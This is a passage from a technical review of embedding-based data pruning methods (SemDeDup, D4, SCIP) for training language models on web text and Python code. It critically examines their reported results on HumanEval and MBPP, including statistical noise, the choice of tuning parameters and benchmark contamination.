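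### Templates on the web

Raw web text also contains duplicates. Tirumala and colleagues embedded and clustered a large sample of web pages, read through the clusters and found that some contained almost only pages generated from one template. One held notices about suspended Californian companies that differed only in name and date of incorporation. Others held hotel search pages, census figures for Indian villages and descriptions of college courses. MinHash had not removed these pages. The company notices nearest the centroid were only 0.012 from it, and a very small spread of distances to the centroid was a good way to find such clusters.

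K-means places centroids where vectors are dense, so template pages take up centroids that would otherwise have gone to real topics, and ordinary documents end up in broader clusters. Template pages also pull centroids towards themselves. In a cluster of 900 hotel search pages and 100 travel articles, the centroid lies at almost the same point as the hotel template, so an article's distance from it measures how little the article resembles a hotel search page rather than how unusual it is as travel writing. Because template pages are nearest to their centroids, prototype pruning deletes them first, and they can use up much of the pruning fraction before it reaches typical documents of any other kind.

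### The D4 algorithm

D4 stands for Document De-Duplication and Diversification. Tirumala and colleagues designed it to remove templated documents before measuring how typical the remaining ones are. It starts from the same embeddings and clusters as SemDeDup and has three steps.

1. Run SemDeDup on the whole dataset and keep a share R_dedup of the documents.
2. Discard the old clusters and run k-means again on the documents that remain.
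3. Delete the documents nearest to their new centroids until a share R_proto remains.

The overall selection ratio is

$$R = R_{\text{dedup}} \times R_{\text{proto}}.$$

The team fixed R_dedup at 0.75 and varied R_proto. The best setting was R = 0.25, which makes R_proto one third. Out of 100 million documents, SemDeDup then deletes 25 million and prototype pruning deletes another 50 million. Two thirds of the documents D4 deletes at this setting are therefore removed for being typical, although D4 is often described as a refinement of SemDeDup.

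The R_dedup value of 0.75 comes from earlier runs with SemDeDup alone, where it was the mildest pruning that improved perplexity across the validation texts. Heavier pruning with SemDeDup tended to remove documents other than templates and near-copies. The team lacked the compute to try other combinations of R_dedup and R_proto, so a better one may well exist.

The D4 team ran k-means with 11,000 clusters, following the SemDeDup paper. This is close to the square root of 100 million, the number of documents the team sampled from the 600 million in the corpus to compute the centroids. D4 sets no quota or minimum for how many documents each cluster keeps. The team checked how evenly the clusters had shrunk and judged that the balance needed no correction.

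### Results on language models

Tirumala and colleagues trained OPT models in three main sizes: 125 million parameters on 3 billion tokens, 1.3 billion on 40 billion, and 6.7 billion on 100 billion. Models of the same size always trained on the same number of tokens, so R = 0.25 required a source dataset four times as large as the training set.

The fullest comparison of methods used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with three training runs for each setting. SemDeDup, prototype pruning and D4 all improved perplexity on a varied set of instructions and answers. D4 improved it most, with the clearest lead at R = 0.25. On individual texts from sources other than web crawls, such as books, patents and film subtitles, no method consistently came first, and accuracy on language tasks varied too much between runs to distinguish the methods. The differences may be small partly because SemDeDup and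 prototype pruning select many of the same documents, since both thin out the dense regions around centroids.

The largest model trained on data selected by D4 at R = 0.25 reached the perplexity of the model trained on random data with about 20% fewer updates. At the end of training, its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was 2 percentage points higher. The team could do only one run of each kind at this size, so the accuracy gain in particular could be partly luck. The saving in updates is better supported, because it also appeared in repeated runs with smaller models and grew with model size.

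None of the 16 tasks involves programming. They include answering school science questions, choosing a sensible ending to a story, and working out what a pronoun refers to. The texts used to measure perplexity include mathematics problems and discussions among programmers, but no collection of source code. D4's results therefore show that deleting typical web pages can help with general language ability, but not what deleting typical programs would do.

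The team also tested D4 without the second round of clustering, so that prototype pruning measured distances from the original centroids. Perplexity was significantly worse on all three groups of validation texts. After re-clustering, few of the very tight clusters remained. These results support the team's account of how templates distort centroids, and they suggest that clustering only once to save time can make the pruning worse.

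The benefit of the first step, SemDeDup, may depend on how thorough the earlier deduplication was. The team ran MinHash with default settings and suspects that a stricter version would have removed more templates, making SemDeDup less necessary.

### Repeating selected documents

In those experiments, Tirumala and colleagues assumed that more data is always available, which is rarely true of code. They therefore also tried a fixed pool of 40 billion tokens. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens each, either in one pass over the whole pool or in two passes over half of it.

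| Training data | Passes | Perplexity outside web crawls | Perplexity on instructions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 billion tokens | 1 | 16.27 | 14.19 |
| Random 20 billion tokens | 2 | 16.39 | 14.37 |
| 20 billion tokens chosen by D4 | 2 | 16.10 | 13.85 |

Two passes over the selected half of the data beat one pass over all of it. The difference of 0.17 on texts outside web crawls is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain is modest, but any gain is notable because the other model saw twice as many different tokens in the same amount of training.

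When a larger source allowed D4 to select new documents instead of repeating old ones, the new documents were usually as good or better. Repeating data selected by D4 clearly beat training on new random data at around two passes, but did worse at close to five. In the central Python experiments, models make about four passes over the pruned data, which is closer to the point where D4 lost its advantage.

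### Worse predictions of web pages

Every selection method, including D4, raised perplexity on held-out text from web crawls, although D4 generally raised it least. The likely reason, as with SemDeDup on C4, is that the held-out pages resemble those that pruning removes. Tirumala and colleagues embedded the held-out pages and found that many lay very close to training documents, in the dense regions that D4 thins out. Among held-out C4 pages, those closest to training documents had the lowest perplexity before pruning and the largest increase after it.

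The team concludes that perplexity on web crawls is a poor measure of a language model. Across its 1.3-billion-parameter runs, models that predicted web pages better did slightly worse on the language tasks, while those that predicted instructions and answers better did better. This is reasonable evidence that the lost ability to predict web pages didn't matter for those tasks. But the explanation doesn't cover mathematics problems and film subtitles, where the passages furthest from the training data were generally the most affected.

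Worse performance in dense regions could matter a great deal for code. It is harmless for hotel search pages, which nobody needs a model to predict well. But HumanEval and MBPP consist of short, conventional functions like those in many tutorials and exercises. If such functions lie near the centroids of a code collection, prototype pruning would delete the examples most useful for these benchmarks and lower the scores.

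### What D4 costs

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with 20% fewer updates saved about 4,300 GPU-hours. Tirumala and colleagues spent 888 GPU-hours embedding 400 billion tokens, four times what the model trained on, to select its training data. They left clustering out of the total because it ran for about a day on one machine without GPUs. The net saving was 3,412 GPU-hours, or roughly 16% of the full training run.

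As with SemDeDup, smaller models gain less. If training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model needed about 1,700 GPU-hours, and a 20% reduction would save about 330. Embedding its 160 billion source tokens would take about 355, so at the scale of the models in the code experiments, D4 would use roughly as much compute as it saves. The team extrapolates net savings of 20% at 65 billion parameters and 22% at 175 billion.

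### A test on manufacturing texts

A later test by another group found that D4 added two stages of processing without improving on SemDeDup. *ManufactuBERT* describes the continued training of RoBERTa-base, a small model that learns by filling in missing words, on web pages about manufacturing. After running SemDeDup, the team clustered the remaining 4.5 million pages again and applied prototype pruning with R_proto = 0.75. It then compared models trained with and without this extra step on FabNER, a test of recognising technical terms in manufacturing abstracts.

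The test is too small to be strong evidence against the original results. It covers one model, one benchmark and one value of R_proto, and the team stopped the comparison at 12,500 training steps instead of the usual 17,500. FabNER scores also change little when the training data changes. Removing 80% of the corpus by deduplication had moved the final score from 83.88 to 84.00, less than the variation between runs. Deduplication let the model reach that level in about 35% fewer steps, but adding D4 produced no comparable further speedup.

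The setting was also unfavourable to D4. If each training sequence held RoBERTa's maximum of 512 tokens and the surviving pages were of average length, the model made about six passes over the deduplicated pages and about eight over the pages D4 kept. Tirumala and colleagues had seen D4's advantage disappear at close to five passes. In D4's favour, the model did equally well with a quarter fewer documents, but both models trained for the same number of steps, so the smaller dataset saved no training time.

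## Removing small clusters and files far from centroids

SemDeDup, prototype pruning and D4 mostly delete documents that resemble many others. The two rules devised for source code instead delete files in the smallest clusters and files far from any centroid. Yang and colleagues derived both rules by damaging Python files on purpose and recording where the embeddings moved. They then deleted real files whose embeddings lay in similar places. They presented this approach, synthetic corruption informed pruning (SCIP), at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023.

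### Four ways to damage a program

Yang and colleagues embedded and clustered the Python files in The Stack, then made damaged copies, each with one of four kinds of damage. They embedded each copy and found its nearest centroid without recomputing the centroids. They used copies that differed from the originals only in the damage because good and bad files collected from GitHub would also differ in topic, author and style, which would make it hard to tell what had moved an embedding.

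| Damage | Original line | Damaged line | Files that changed cluster | Files whose distance from the centroid changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets removed | `for i in range(10):` | `for i in range(10:` | 77% | 49% |
| Variables renamed in some places | `counter += 1` | `ctr += 1` | 89% | 57% |
| Conditions altered | `if a == b:` | `if a != b:` | 2% | 2% |
| Array indices shifted | `value = array[i]` | `value = array[i+1]` | 23% | 20% |

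The last column counts only changes of at least 0.01. Among the files that moved, damaged copies tended to be in smaller clusters and farther from centroids than their originals, especially after bracket removal and renaming.

Yang and colleagues class missing brackets and renamed variables as syntax errors, which stop a file from running. They class altered conditions and shifted indices as content errors, which may let the file run but give wrong results. Renaming variables doesn't quite fit the first class. The main text describes the new names as syntactically invalid, but `ctr` in the paper's example is a valid name. Python accepts the line and fails only when executing it, because `ctr` has no value yet.

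### Broken syntax and wrong logic

Missing brackets and inconsistent names moved most files to another cluster. Shifted indices moved fewer, and reversed conditions moved only 2%, even though reversing a condition can make a program useless. The signal behind SCIP therefore mostly tracks syntax errors and undefined names, and contains very little information about wrong logic.

Some of this difference may come from the size of the edit. A typical Python file has many more closing brackets than comparisons, and altering conditions doesn't change a file that has no comparisons. Yang and colleagues don't report how much text each kind of damage changed, so their figures can't separate the effect of a syntax error from that of a large edit.

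Other evidence suggests that even current embedding models are poor at detecting wrong logic. In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) took 939 short Python tasks, each with a correct function and up to four copies that each contained one small error, such as a wrong comparison or an index off by one. They measured how close each version's embedding was to that of an English description of the task. The best model ranked the correct function closest for 33% of the descriptions, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random among five versions.

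Across 23 embedding setups, a faulty copy of a function was at least as close to the function's description as the correct version was in 44% of comparisons. For wrong comparison operators, the figure was 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In four models that Kapoor and Khan tested further, putting two to four errors into the same function made the faulty copy no easier to tell from the correct one. They didn't test StarEncoder, the model SCIP uses, and they measured closeness to a description, not distance from a centroid. Even so, a newer embedding model probably wouldn't be enough to make SCIP find logical errors.

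### The algorithm

SCIP bases its deletion method on the experiment. It follows the common procedure through the clustering step, using StarEncoder embeddings and k = 100. StarEncoder comes from the *StarCoder* project (2023), which used it to detect personal data in source code. The user chooses the pruning fraction p and a weight α between 0 and 1, which divides p between removing small clusters and removing files far from centroids.

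1. For each file, record the size of its cluster and its cosine distance from the centroid.
2. Rank the files by cluster size, smallest first, and delete files from the top of the list until a share αp of the dataset is gone.
3. Rank the remaining files by distance, furthest first, and delete another (1 − α)p.

Setting α = 1 prunes only small clusters, and setting α = 0 prunes only files far from centroids. Yang and colleagues set p to 20% and settled on α = 0.8. With these values, small-cluster pruning deletes 0.8 × 20% = 16% of the files, about 2 million, and far-from-centroid pruning deletes another 4%, about 500,000. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2024) later used the same split in *Brevity is the soul of wit* when comparing SCIP with other methods.

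The corruption experiment suggested which files to delete, but not how many or how to divide the deletions. Yang and colleagues trained a model for each of six values of α and chose among them by benchmark scores.

Using both rules makes some sense because each catches files that the other misses. If a small group of unusual files forms its own cluster, the centroid lies among them, so their distances to it can be short. The distance rule then misses them, but the size rule ranks them near the top for removal because their cluster is small. A single strange file in a large cluster ranks high for removal by distance and low by cluster size.

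Small-cluster pruning is unusual in that it deletes whole clusters. The 15 smallest of 100 clusters can't hold more than 15% of the files, so deleting 16% takes at least 16 clusters, and more if the clusters differ in size. Only the last of these clusters may keep some of its files. All files in a cluster have the same rank, and the published pseudocode doesn't specify which to delete first. Sorscher and colleagues set a minimum for each image category, which guarded against a similar loss of whole categories.

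### Do damaged files explain these regions?

SCIP finds that files move to certain regions of embedding space when they are damaged, and infers that real files in those regions are likely to be bad. This inference is weaker than it looks because it depends on how many real files are damaged to begin with and what else lies in the same regions.

In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) ran Python's compiler on about 41 million code samples from The Stack v2, a later version of the collection, and 9.7% did not compile because of syntax errors. If the share is similar in the version that Yang and colleagues used, deleting 20% of the files must remove more files that compile than files that don't, even if it catches every file with a syntax error. If it catches only half of them, about three quarters of the deleted files compile.

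The share of truly broken files is probably below 9.7%, since Fujii and colleagues tested against Python 3.10, which also rejects many valid Python 2 programs. These figures show that syntax errors can't be the main reason for most of SCIP's deletions. They don't show that SCIP deletes good files, because a file that compiles can still be worthless for training. Pruning aimed at syntax errors could use a compiler instead of embeddings.

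The experiment also lacks a control group of harmless edits. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, have since shown how much such edits matter. They had a language model rewrite 300 short programs in C++, Java and Python, for example by renaming variables, restructuring functions or adding code that has no effect. They kept only versions that still passed 100 tests, and compared the embeddings of each pair in 14 models.

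All 14 models gave the rewritten programs different embeddings, and larger rewrites moved them further. In UniXcoder, a 125-million-parameter code model from 2022, extensive renaming and reformatting moved a program by an average cosine distance of 0.29, and adding a lot of code that does nothing moved it by 0.45. In the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the same changes moved programs by only 0.08 and 0.09. Rewriting loops and branches had the smallest effect in every model, which fits the weak response to altered conditions in the SCIP experiment. StarEncoder wasn't among the 14 models, but it probably doesn't respond only to damage.

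Files that change clusters for any reason would also tend to end up in smaller ones. Suppose one cluster has 900 files and another has 100, and an edit pushes every file into the other cluster. The 900 files that started in the larger cluster, 90% of the total, then land in the smaller one. Distance has a similar bias. K-means places centroids as close as possible to the original files, so pushing those files in random directions would, on average, take them further from the centroids. Some of the pattern Yang and colleagues found could therefore appear even if no edit had damaged anything.

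When Singh and colleagues repeated the clustering, 37 of the 100 centroids lay very close together, so a file near them could switch clusters after a tiny shift. This may help explain why removing brackets moved 77% of files to another cluster but changed the distance from the centroid by at least 0.01 for only 49%. Cluster size is also a questionable measure of rarity, because k-means can split one dense group of similar files into several clusters, each smaller than the group.

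### What the rules delete in practice

Yang and colleagues print four of the files that their rules rank highest for deletion. The two furthest from their centroids contain a lot of meaningless symbols. The two from the smallest clusters look like ordinary working code. One is a set of unit tests for a machine-learning library, and the other belongs to a program for analysing biological data. Yang and colleagues object to the first because it repeats several similar functions, and to the second because of its very long lines and uninformative file paths. Four files are far too few to judge a method that deletes 2.5 million, but neither of these complaints has anything to do with the four kinds of damage. (Singh and colleagues found that a file's position in this embedding space also depends heavily on its length.)

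Small clusters and files far from centroids may also contain rare code worth learning from. A public code collection has many web applications and few programs for, say, reading seismic data, so the seismic programs could easily form a small cluster. *Mapping the Concept Landscape* (2026), which proposes pruning by graphs of concepts instead, argues that embedding-based methods may systematically discard rare but important concepts.

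In *Balanced Data Sampling for Language Model Training with Clustering*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) take the opposite approach, treating small clusters as material that ordinary training neglects. Their method, ClusterClip, draws training documents equally often from every cluster, so a document in a small cluster appears more often than under random sampling. To prevent the model from memorising these documents, ClusterClip stops using a cluster once the model has trained on it a set number of times, five in most of their experiments.

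Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a collection of instructions and answers. ClusterClip beat random sampling on three of the four tests, including science questions, where it scored 81.4% against 79.8%. It did worse on school mathematics, scoring 58.7% against 61.5%. They also continued training Llama 2 on a mixture of scientific papers, web pages and code, and ClusterClip gave the best results of the sampling methods they compared.

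These results show that a small cluster can be worth extra training, so its size alone is a poor reason to delete it. Density-based pruning, the quota method of Abbas and colleagues, doesn't base its quotas on cluster size. The results don't refute SCIP, though, because none of the tests was a coding benchmark and both training sets were more carefully selected than public GitHub files.

### Ten files and two deletions

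To see how the rules differ, suppose a dataset has ten files in three clusters and each rule may delete two files.

| Cluster | Distances of its files from the centroid |
|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.10, 0.40 |
| B | 0.01, 0.12, 0.20 |
| C | 0.15, 0.15 |

The files at 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 in cluster A are near-copies of each other, so they count as semantic duplicates. There are no other duplicates.

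- SemDeDup keeps the near-copy furthest from the centroid, at 0.04, and deletes the ones at 0.02 and 0.03.
- Prototype pruning deletes the two files closest to a centroid, which are the one at 0.01 in B and the one at 0.02 in A.
- Small-cluster pruning deletes both files in C, so the cluster disappears.
- Far-from-centroid pruning deletes the file at 0.40 in A and the one at 0.20 in B.

Together, the four rules delete seven different files. SemDeDup and prototype pruning both delete the file at 0.02 in A, which is the only overlap. Every rule except SemDeDup keeps at least two of the near-copies.

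The combined SCIP rule with α = 0.5 would delete one file from C and then the file at 0.40. The table isn't enough to work out which files D4 would delete, because D4's second clustering changes the distances.

The table doesn't show which deletions are right. Its numbers would be the same whether the two files in C were broken scripts or the only programs in the dataset that read a particular file format.

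### Typical files or outliers

Prototype pruning and far-from-centroid pruning both rank files by distance from the centroid, but prototype pruning deletes the closest files and far-from-centroid pruning deletes the farthest. The ten files in the example are at distances 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40, so prototype pruning deletes the file at 0.01 first and far-from-centroid pruning starts with the file at 0.40. If each method deletes 20% of a dataset, both keep the middle 60%, and each keeps the 20% that the other deletes.

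The disagreement comes from different assumptions about outliers. Sorscher and colleagues wrote that the hardest images in their ranking "look like idiosyncratic outliers", but still considered them worth keeping. Yang and colleagues assumed that outliers in code are likely to be bad files.

Each assumption can be right for some data. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2025) explains the trade-off in work on images. Unusual examples tend to contribute most to a model's performance when the dataset is clean, but a rule that favours them also keeps corrupted examples when there are many. Keeping only typical examples avoids that but discards unusual examples that are correct and informative.

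This makes far-from-centroid pruning more plausible for files from GitHub than for a curated collection like ImageNet. The trade-off still depends on how many of the outliers are bad, which the corruption experiment didn't measure.

If pruning files far from centroids raises benchmark scores, the outliers may have been bad training data, but there are two other possible explanations. The perceptron theory of Sorscher and colleagues favours keeping easy examples when data are scarce, and typical files may be better preparation for the benchmarks' short, conventional problems. The advantage should shrink as the code collection grows if scarcity is the reason, or on tests of less common programming tasks if the benchmarks are the reason.

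The two rules could also both be partly right, with redundant files close to centroids and broken ones far from them. Singh and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of short, automatically generated Django migrations, which are scripts that update the structure of a website's database. They made up about 3% of the Python files in The Stack and were tightly packed in the embedding space. Since such files tend to be close to a centroid, far-from-centroid pruning would keep nearly all of them, while prototype pruning would delete many of them early.

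Acharya and colleagues describe an existing compromise, which keeps the examples whose distance from the centroid is closest to the median. In the ten-file example, the median distances are 0.04 in cluster A, 0.12 in B and 0.15 in C. The two files furthest from their cluster's median are the one at 0.40 in A and the one at 0.01 in B, so applying the rule within each cluster would delete one outlier and one typical file.

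Acharya and colleagues object that this compromise still measures distance from an average, which corrupted data can shift. They instead use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. It tolerates corruption in up to half of the data. For code, a single bad file has almost no influence on the centroid of a cluster with 126,000 members, because every vector has length 1. A large group of similar junk files could still shift the centroid, much as templated web pages shifted centroids before D4 removed them.

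## The methods compared on two coding benchmarks

Yang and colleagues ran SemDeDup, prototype pruning, D4 and their own rules on the same Python files and tested the resulting models on HumanEval and MBPP. The combined SCIP rule scored highest on HumanEval and small-cluster pruning scored highest on MBPP, but no method beat unpruned data on both. Nearly all the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

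### The experiment

Yang and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's general language model, already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on the Python part of The Stack, following the approach behind Meta's Code Llama. Each method removed 20% of the 12.6 million files, and a control removed 20% at random. They trained every model for 56,000 steps.

| Files deleted | HumanEval | Solved, of 164 | MBPP | Solved, of 500 |
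|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41 | 33.4% | 167 |
| Random | 24.0% | about 39 | 31.9% | about 160 |
| Prototype pruning | 23.8% | 39 | 32.2% | 161 |
| SemDeDup | 20.7% | 34 | 32.4% | 162 |
| D4 | 23.2% | 38 | 31.2% | 156 |
| Small clusters | 23.2% | 38 | 35.0% | 175 |
| Far from centroids | 26.8% | 44 | 30.8% | 154 |
| Combined SCIP rule | 28.0% | 46 | 33.0% | 165 |

The problem counts come from the percentages and assume that each model gave one answer per problem. The paper doesn't state this, but every score matches a whole number of problems except the one for random deletion, which is an average of three runs.

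The MBPP counts assume 500 problems, although Yang and colleagues write that they used the 426 repaired ones. With one answer per problem, a score of 33.4% is impossible on 426 problems, since 142 correct answers give 33.3% and 143 give 33.6%. On 500 problems, it is exactly 167 correct answers. All ten of the paper's different MBPP scores from single runs are possible with 500 problems, but only five are possible with 426. The models therefore probably answered the original test set, whose wording is harder. This affects comparisons with other papers but hardly affects those within the table.

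With small-cluster pruning, the model solved eight more MBPP problems than the model trained on unpruned data, but three fewer HumanEval problems. With far-from-centroid pruning, it solved three more on HumanEval and thirteen fewer on MBPP. With the combined rule, it solved five more on HumanEval and two fewer on MBPP. The models trained with SemDeDup, prototype pruning and D4 solved fewer problems than the unpruned baseline on both benchmarks.

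The combined rule is the only one that beats random deletion on both benchmarks. (Equal numbers of files don't mean equal numbers of tokens, and the methods differed widely in how many tokens they deleted.)

Which method does best also depends on how the two benchmarks are weighted. The combined rule has the highest average of the two percentages, at 30.5%, compared with 29.2% without pruning. Small-cluster pruning solves the most problems across both benchmarks, 213 of 664. The combined rule, which is the best-known SCIP result, solves 211, three more than the unpruned model's 208.

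### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark contains only a sample of the problems that someone could have written, so a model's score depends partly on which problems happen to be in it. For a model that solves a share p of n problems, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the unpruned model's score is about 3.4 percentage points on HumanEval and 2.1 on MBPP. The combined rule leads by three points on HumanEval, which is less than the standard error of either model's score.

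All the models answered the same problems, so comparing two of them problem by problem is more sensitive than comparing their totals. A sign test does this using only the problems that exactly one of the two models solved. It calculates the probability that fair coin flips would split those problems at least as unevenly as observed.

The combined rule's model solved five more HumanEval problems than the unpruned model. This gain can't be statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-sided sign test, whichever problems the models solved. The test uses only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. The p-value is lowest if the combined rule's model solved everything the unpruned model solved plus five more problems, and even then it is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. If the combined rule's model alone solved ten problems and the unpruned model alone solved five, the p-value rises to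 0.30.

Yang and colleagues don't report which problems each model solved, but results from other models can be used to estimate how often two similar models disagree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of language models across many benchmarks and found that, on most of them, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores was about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For two models that each solve about 25% of HumanEval, this implies that one solves a problem the other fails on roughly 31 of the 164 problems. A model with a five-problem lead would have solved about 18 of those 31, and the other model about 13. If each of the 31 were decided by a fair coin flip, the split would be at least that uneven 47% of the time.

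By the same rule, a difference between two models has to reach about 6.6 points on HumanEval or 4.1 on MBPP to be significant. No pruning method differs from the unpruned model by that much on either benchmark. The largest difference on HumanEval is SemDeDup's, at 4.3 points below the unpruned model. Small-cluster pruning has the best result on MBPP, 1.6 points above the unpruned model.

Two gaps between pruning methods are right at the threshold. The combined rule beats SemDeDup by 7.3 points on HumanEval, and small-cluster pruning beats far-from-centroid pruning by 4.2 points on MBPP. However, these are the widest gaps among the 28 pairs that the eight rows form on each benchmark. With that many pairs, one or two such gaps are likely even if all the methods are equally good.

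Wang's rule can also be used to check the whole table. The rule gives the SE of the difference between two scores, and each model contributes half the variance. The scores of equally good models should therefore have a standard deviation of SE/√2, or about 2.4 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on MBPP. The seven single-run scores in the table have standard deviations of 2.5 and 1.4 points, so the table looks almost exactly as it would if the choice of files to delete made no difference. Noise could still hide real effects of a point or two, and the rule may overstate the noise here because all seven models started from the same weights and may agree more often than Wang's pairs did.

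If each model answered each problem once, a benchmark would need about 800 problems of HumanEval's difficulty for a true three-point difference to reach the 5% significance level even half the time. It is easier to generate many answers to each existing problem and average their scores. Wang estimates that this lowers the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval from about 8 points to between 2 and 4 for models that solve half the problems.

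### One training run per method

Averaging answers doesn't remove the randomness in training, because a model trained twice on the same files with different random seeds would score slightly differently. Yang and colleagues averaged the scores for random deletion over three seeds but report no repeated runs for any other row of the table.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured this kind of chance variation by training the same 7-billion-parameter model ten times, changing only the seed that sets its initial weights. The models solved 11.9% of HumanEval problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points. With that much variation, two runs on identical data would differ by three points or more almost a quarter of the time. The variation may be smaller in the pruning experiment, where training didn't start from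 random weights. The study did not include MBPP.

Fine-tuning runs that start from the same weights can still produce very different scores. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports repeated runs of CodeLlama-7B on a set of coding instructions. With the full dataset, the model scored 48.6% ± 4.6 on HumanEval and 64.5% ± 1.3 on MBPP. Other settings in the same table varied by as little as 0.9 points on HumanEval, so there is no single figure for the noise. *Efficient Code LLM Training via Distribution-Consistent and Diversity-Aware Data Selection* (2025) reports results for models fine-tuned on different amounts of data chosen by K-Center, a method that picks examples far apart from each other. The results held up fairly well on MBPP but fluctuated strongly on HumanEval.

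A convincing comparison needs both several training runs and more problems. Wang points out that repeating the runs is not enough, because every run is tested on the same problems. If one method's data happen to suit a few HumanEval problems, the advantage will reappear with every seed but may vanish on a new set of problems.

### The choice of α

The combined rule had a further advantage over the other methods because Yang and colleagues chose α, the weight on small clusters, based on benchmark scores. The table gives the results for all six values of α.

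| α | Deleted from small clusters | Deleted far from centroids | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0% | 20% | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 16% | 22.6% | 31.6% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 6% | 23.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 4% | 28.0% | 33.0% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 0% | 23.2% | 35.0% |

On HumanEval, the score rises from 23.8% to 28.0% as α goes from 0.7 to the chosen value of 0.8, then falls to 23.2% at 1.0. Noise is a simpler explanation for this peak than the changes in training data. Moving from 0.7 to 0.8 deletes at most another 2% of the files, all from small clusters, and restores the same number far from centroids, so the two training sets share at least 97.5% of their files. The few files deleted at 0.8 may have made the model fail seven more problems when they were included. But α = 1.0 deletes them too, so the 4% of files it restores would also have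 to be just as harmful.

Picking the best of several noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. If all six settings were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the highest would exceed the mean by about 3 points on average, close to the 3.3-point gap in the HumanEval sweep. The six settings average 24.7% on HumanEval and 32.6% on MBPP, slightly below the unpruned model on both benchmarks and slightly above random deletion.

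Yang and colleagues could have avoided this issue by choosing α on problems outside the test set. Austin and colleagues set aside 374 MBPP problems for fine-tuning and 90 for validation, all separate from the 500 test problems.

MBPP scores rise fairly steadily with α; only the 33.2% at α = 0.5 is out of order. If the six scores were shuffled at random, they would come at least this close to a steady rise about 3% of the time, and to a steady rise or fall about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence, but it uses six training runs instead of two. It suggests that, for MBPP, deleting small clusters does less harm than deleting files far from centroids. HumanEval scores show no such trend.

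### Typical files and outliers

The pruning methods rank differently on code than on web text. D4 did best on web text in Tirumala and colleagues' experiments, but on Python files it scored below random deletion on both benchmarks. If these differences are more than noise, there are several possible explanations, but each accounts for only some of the results in the table.

If the Python files count as scarce data, the theory of Sorscher and colleagues implies that far-from-centroid pruning, which keeps typical files, should do better than prototype pruning. Far-from-centroid pruning led to more solved problems on HumanEval (44 against 39) but fewer on MBPP (154 against 161). The theory doesn't explain why the better method would depend on the benchmark, or define how much data counts as scarce for a model already trained on a large amount of text.

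Prototype pruning may trail on HumanEval because the benchmarks resemble typical files, but this explanation has the same difficulty, since MBPP also consists of short, conventional functions. Austin and colleagues classified 58% of a sample of 100 MBPP problems as mathematical and 43% as list processing, with some in both groups.

Yang and colleagues suggest that different data helps on the two benchmarks because their tasks differ. The formats differ, for example. A HumanEval problem looks like the beginning of an ordinary Python file, while an MBPP problem opens with an English sentence that addresses the model as an expert programmer and ends with a marker for where the answer begins. The model has to learn the MBPP format from the solved examples. Deleting odd files might help a model continue ordinary code without helping it follow examples. This explanation could fit almost any pattern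 of results, because it doesn't predict which pruning rule should help on which benchmark. A simple test would be to present the MBPP problems in HumanEval's format.

Limited data may explain why the three older methods did poorly on both benchmarks. In most of the web experiments, D4 could replace deleted documents with new ones, while a model trained on a fixed set of Python files can only repeat what is left. But the SCIP rules were tested under the same limit and still improved scores on one benchmark or the other.

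Yang and colleagues also deleted only 20% of the files, far less than the 75% of documents deleted in D4's best setting on web data. They don't say how they divided the deletions between D4's two steps, or what distance threshold they used for SemDeDup. A developer can therefore learn little from these results about D4 at its recommended strength.

### SemDeDup's low score on HumanEval

SemDeDup's 20.7% is the lowest HumanEval score in the table, and it is surprising because other forms of deduplication have helped models write code. *The Stack* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, concludes that removing near-copies is important for competitive results on benchmarks of this kind. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) removes repeated passages from within web pages that contain code. After 36,000 training steps,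 scores were higher than without deduplication on all four coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Without deduplication | With deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 51.5 | 57.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 36.9 | 39.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| FullStackBench | 35.3 | 37.4 |

BigCodeBench tests programs that use many software libraries, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from recent programming contests, so the gains extended beyond short exercises. Both results concern repeated text, whereas SemDeDup deletes whole files because their embeddings are similar.

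One possible reason for the contrast is that the Python files contained few near-copies to begin with. The Stack has a second version with near-copies removed, and Yang and colleagues don't say which version they used. They may have used the second, since their 12.6 million files are close to the 12 million Python files that *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) reports for StarCoder's training data, which came from a near-deduplicated selection of The Stack. If their files had also been deduplicated, SemDeDup could delete 20% of them only by treating merely similar programs as duplicates, and the loss would then come from discarding useful variety. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why SemDeDup scored slightly above random deletion on MBPP.

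Another possibility is that the deleted files contained solutions to the benchmark problems. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched Python code from The Stack for programs that matched the benchmarks' reference solutions, either in text or, ignoring variable names, in structure. They found a full match for 18.9% of HumanEval problems and 20.8% of MBPP problems.

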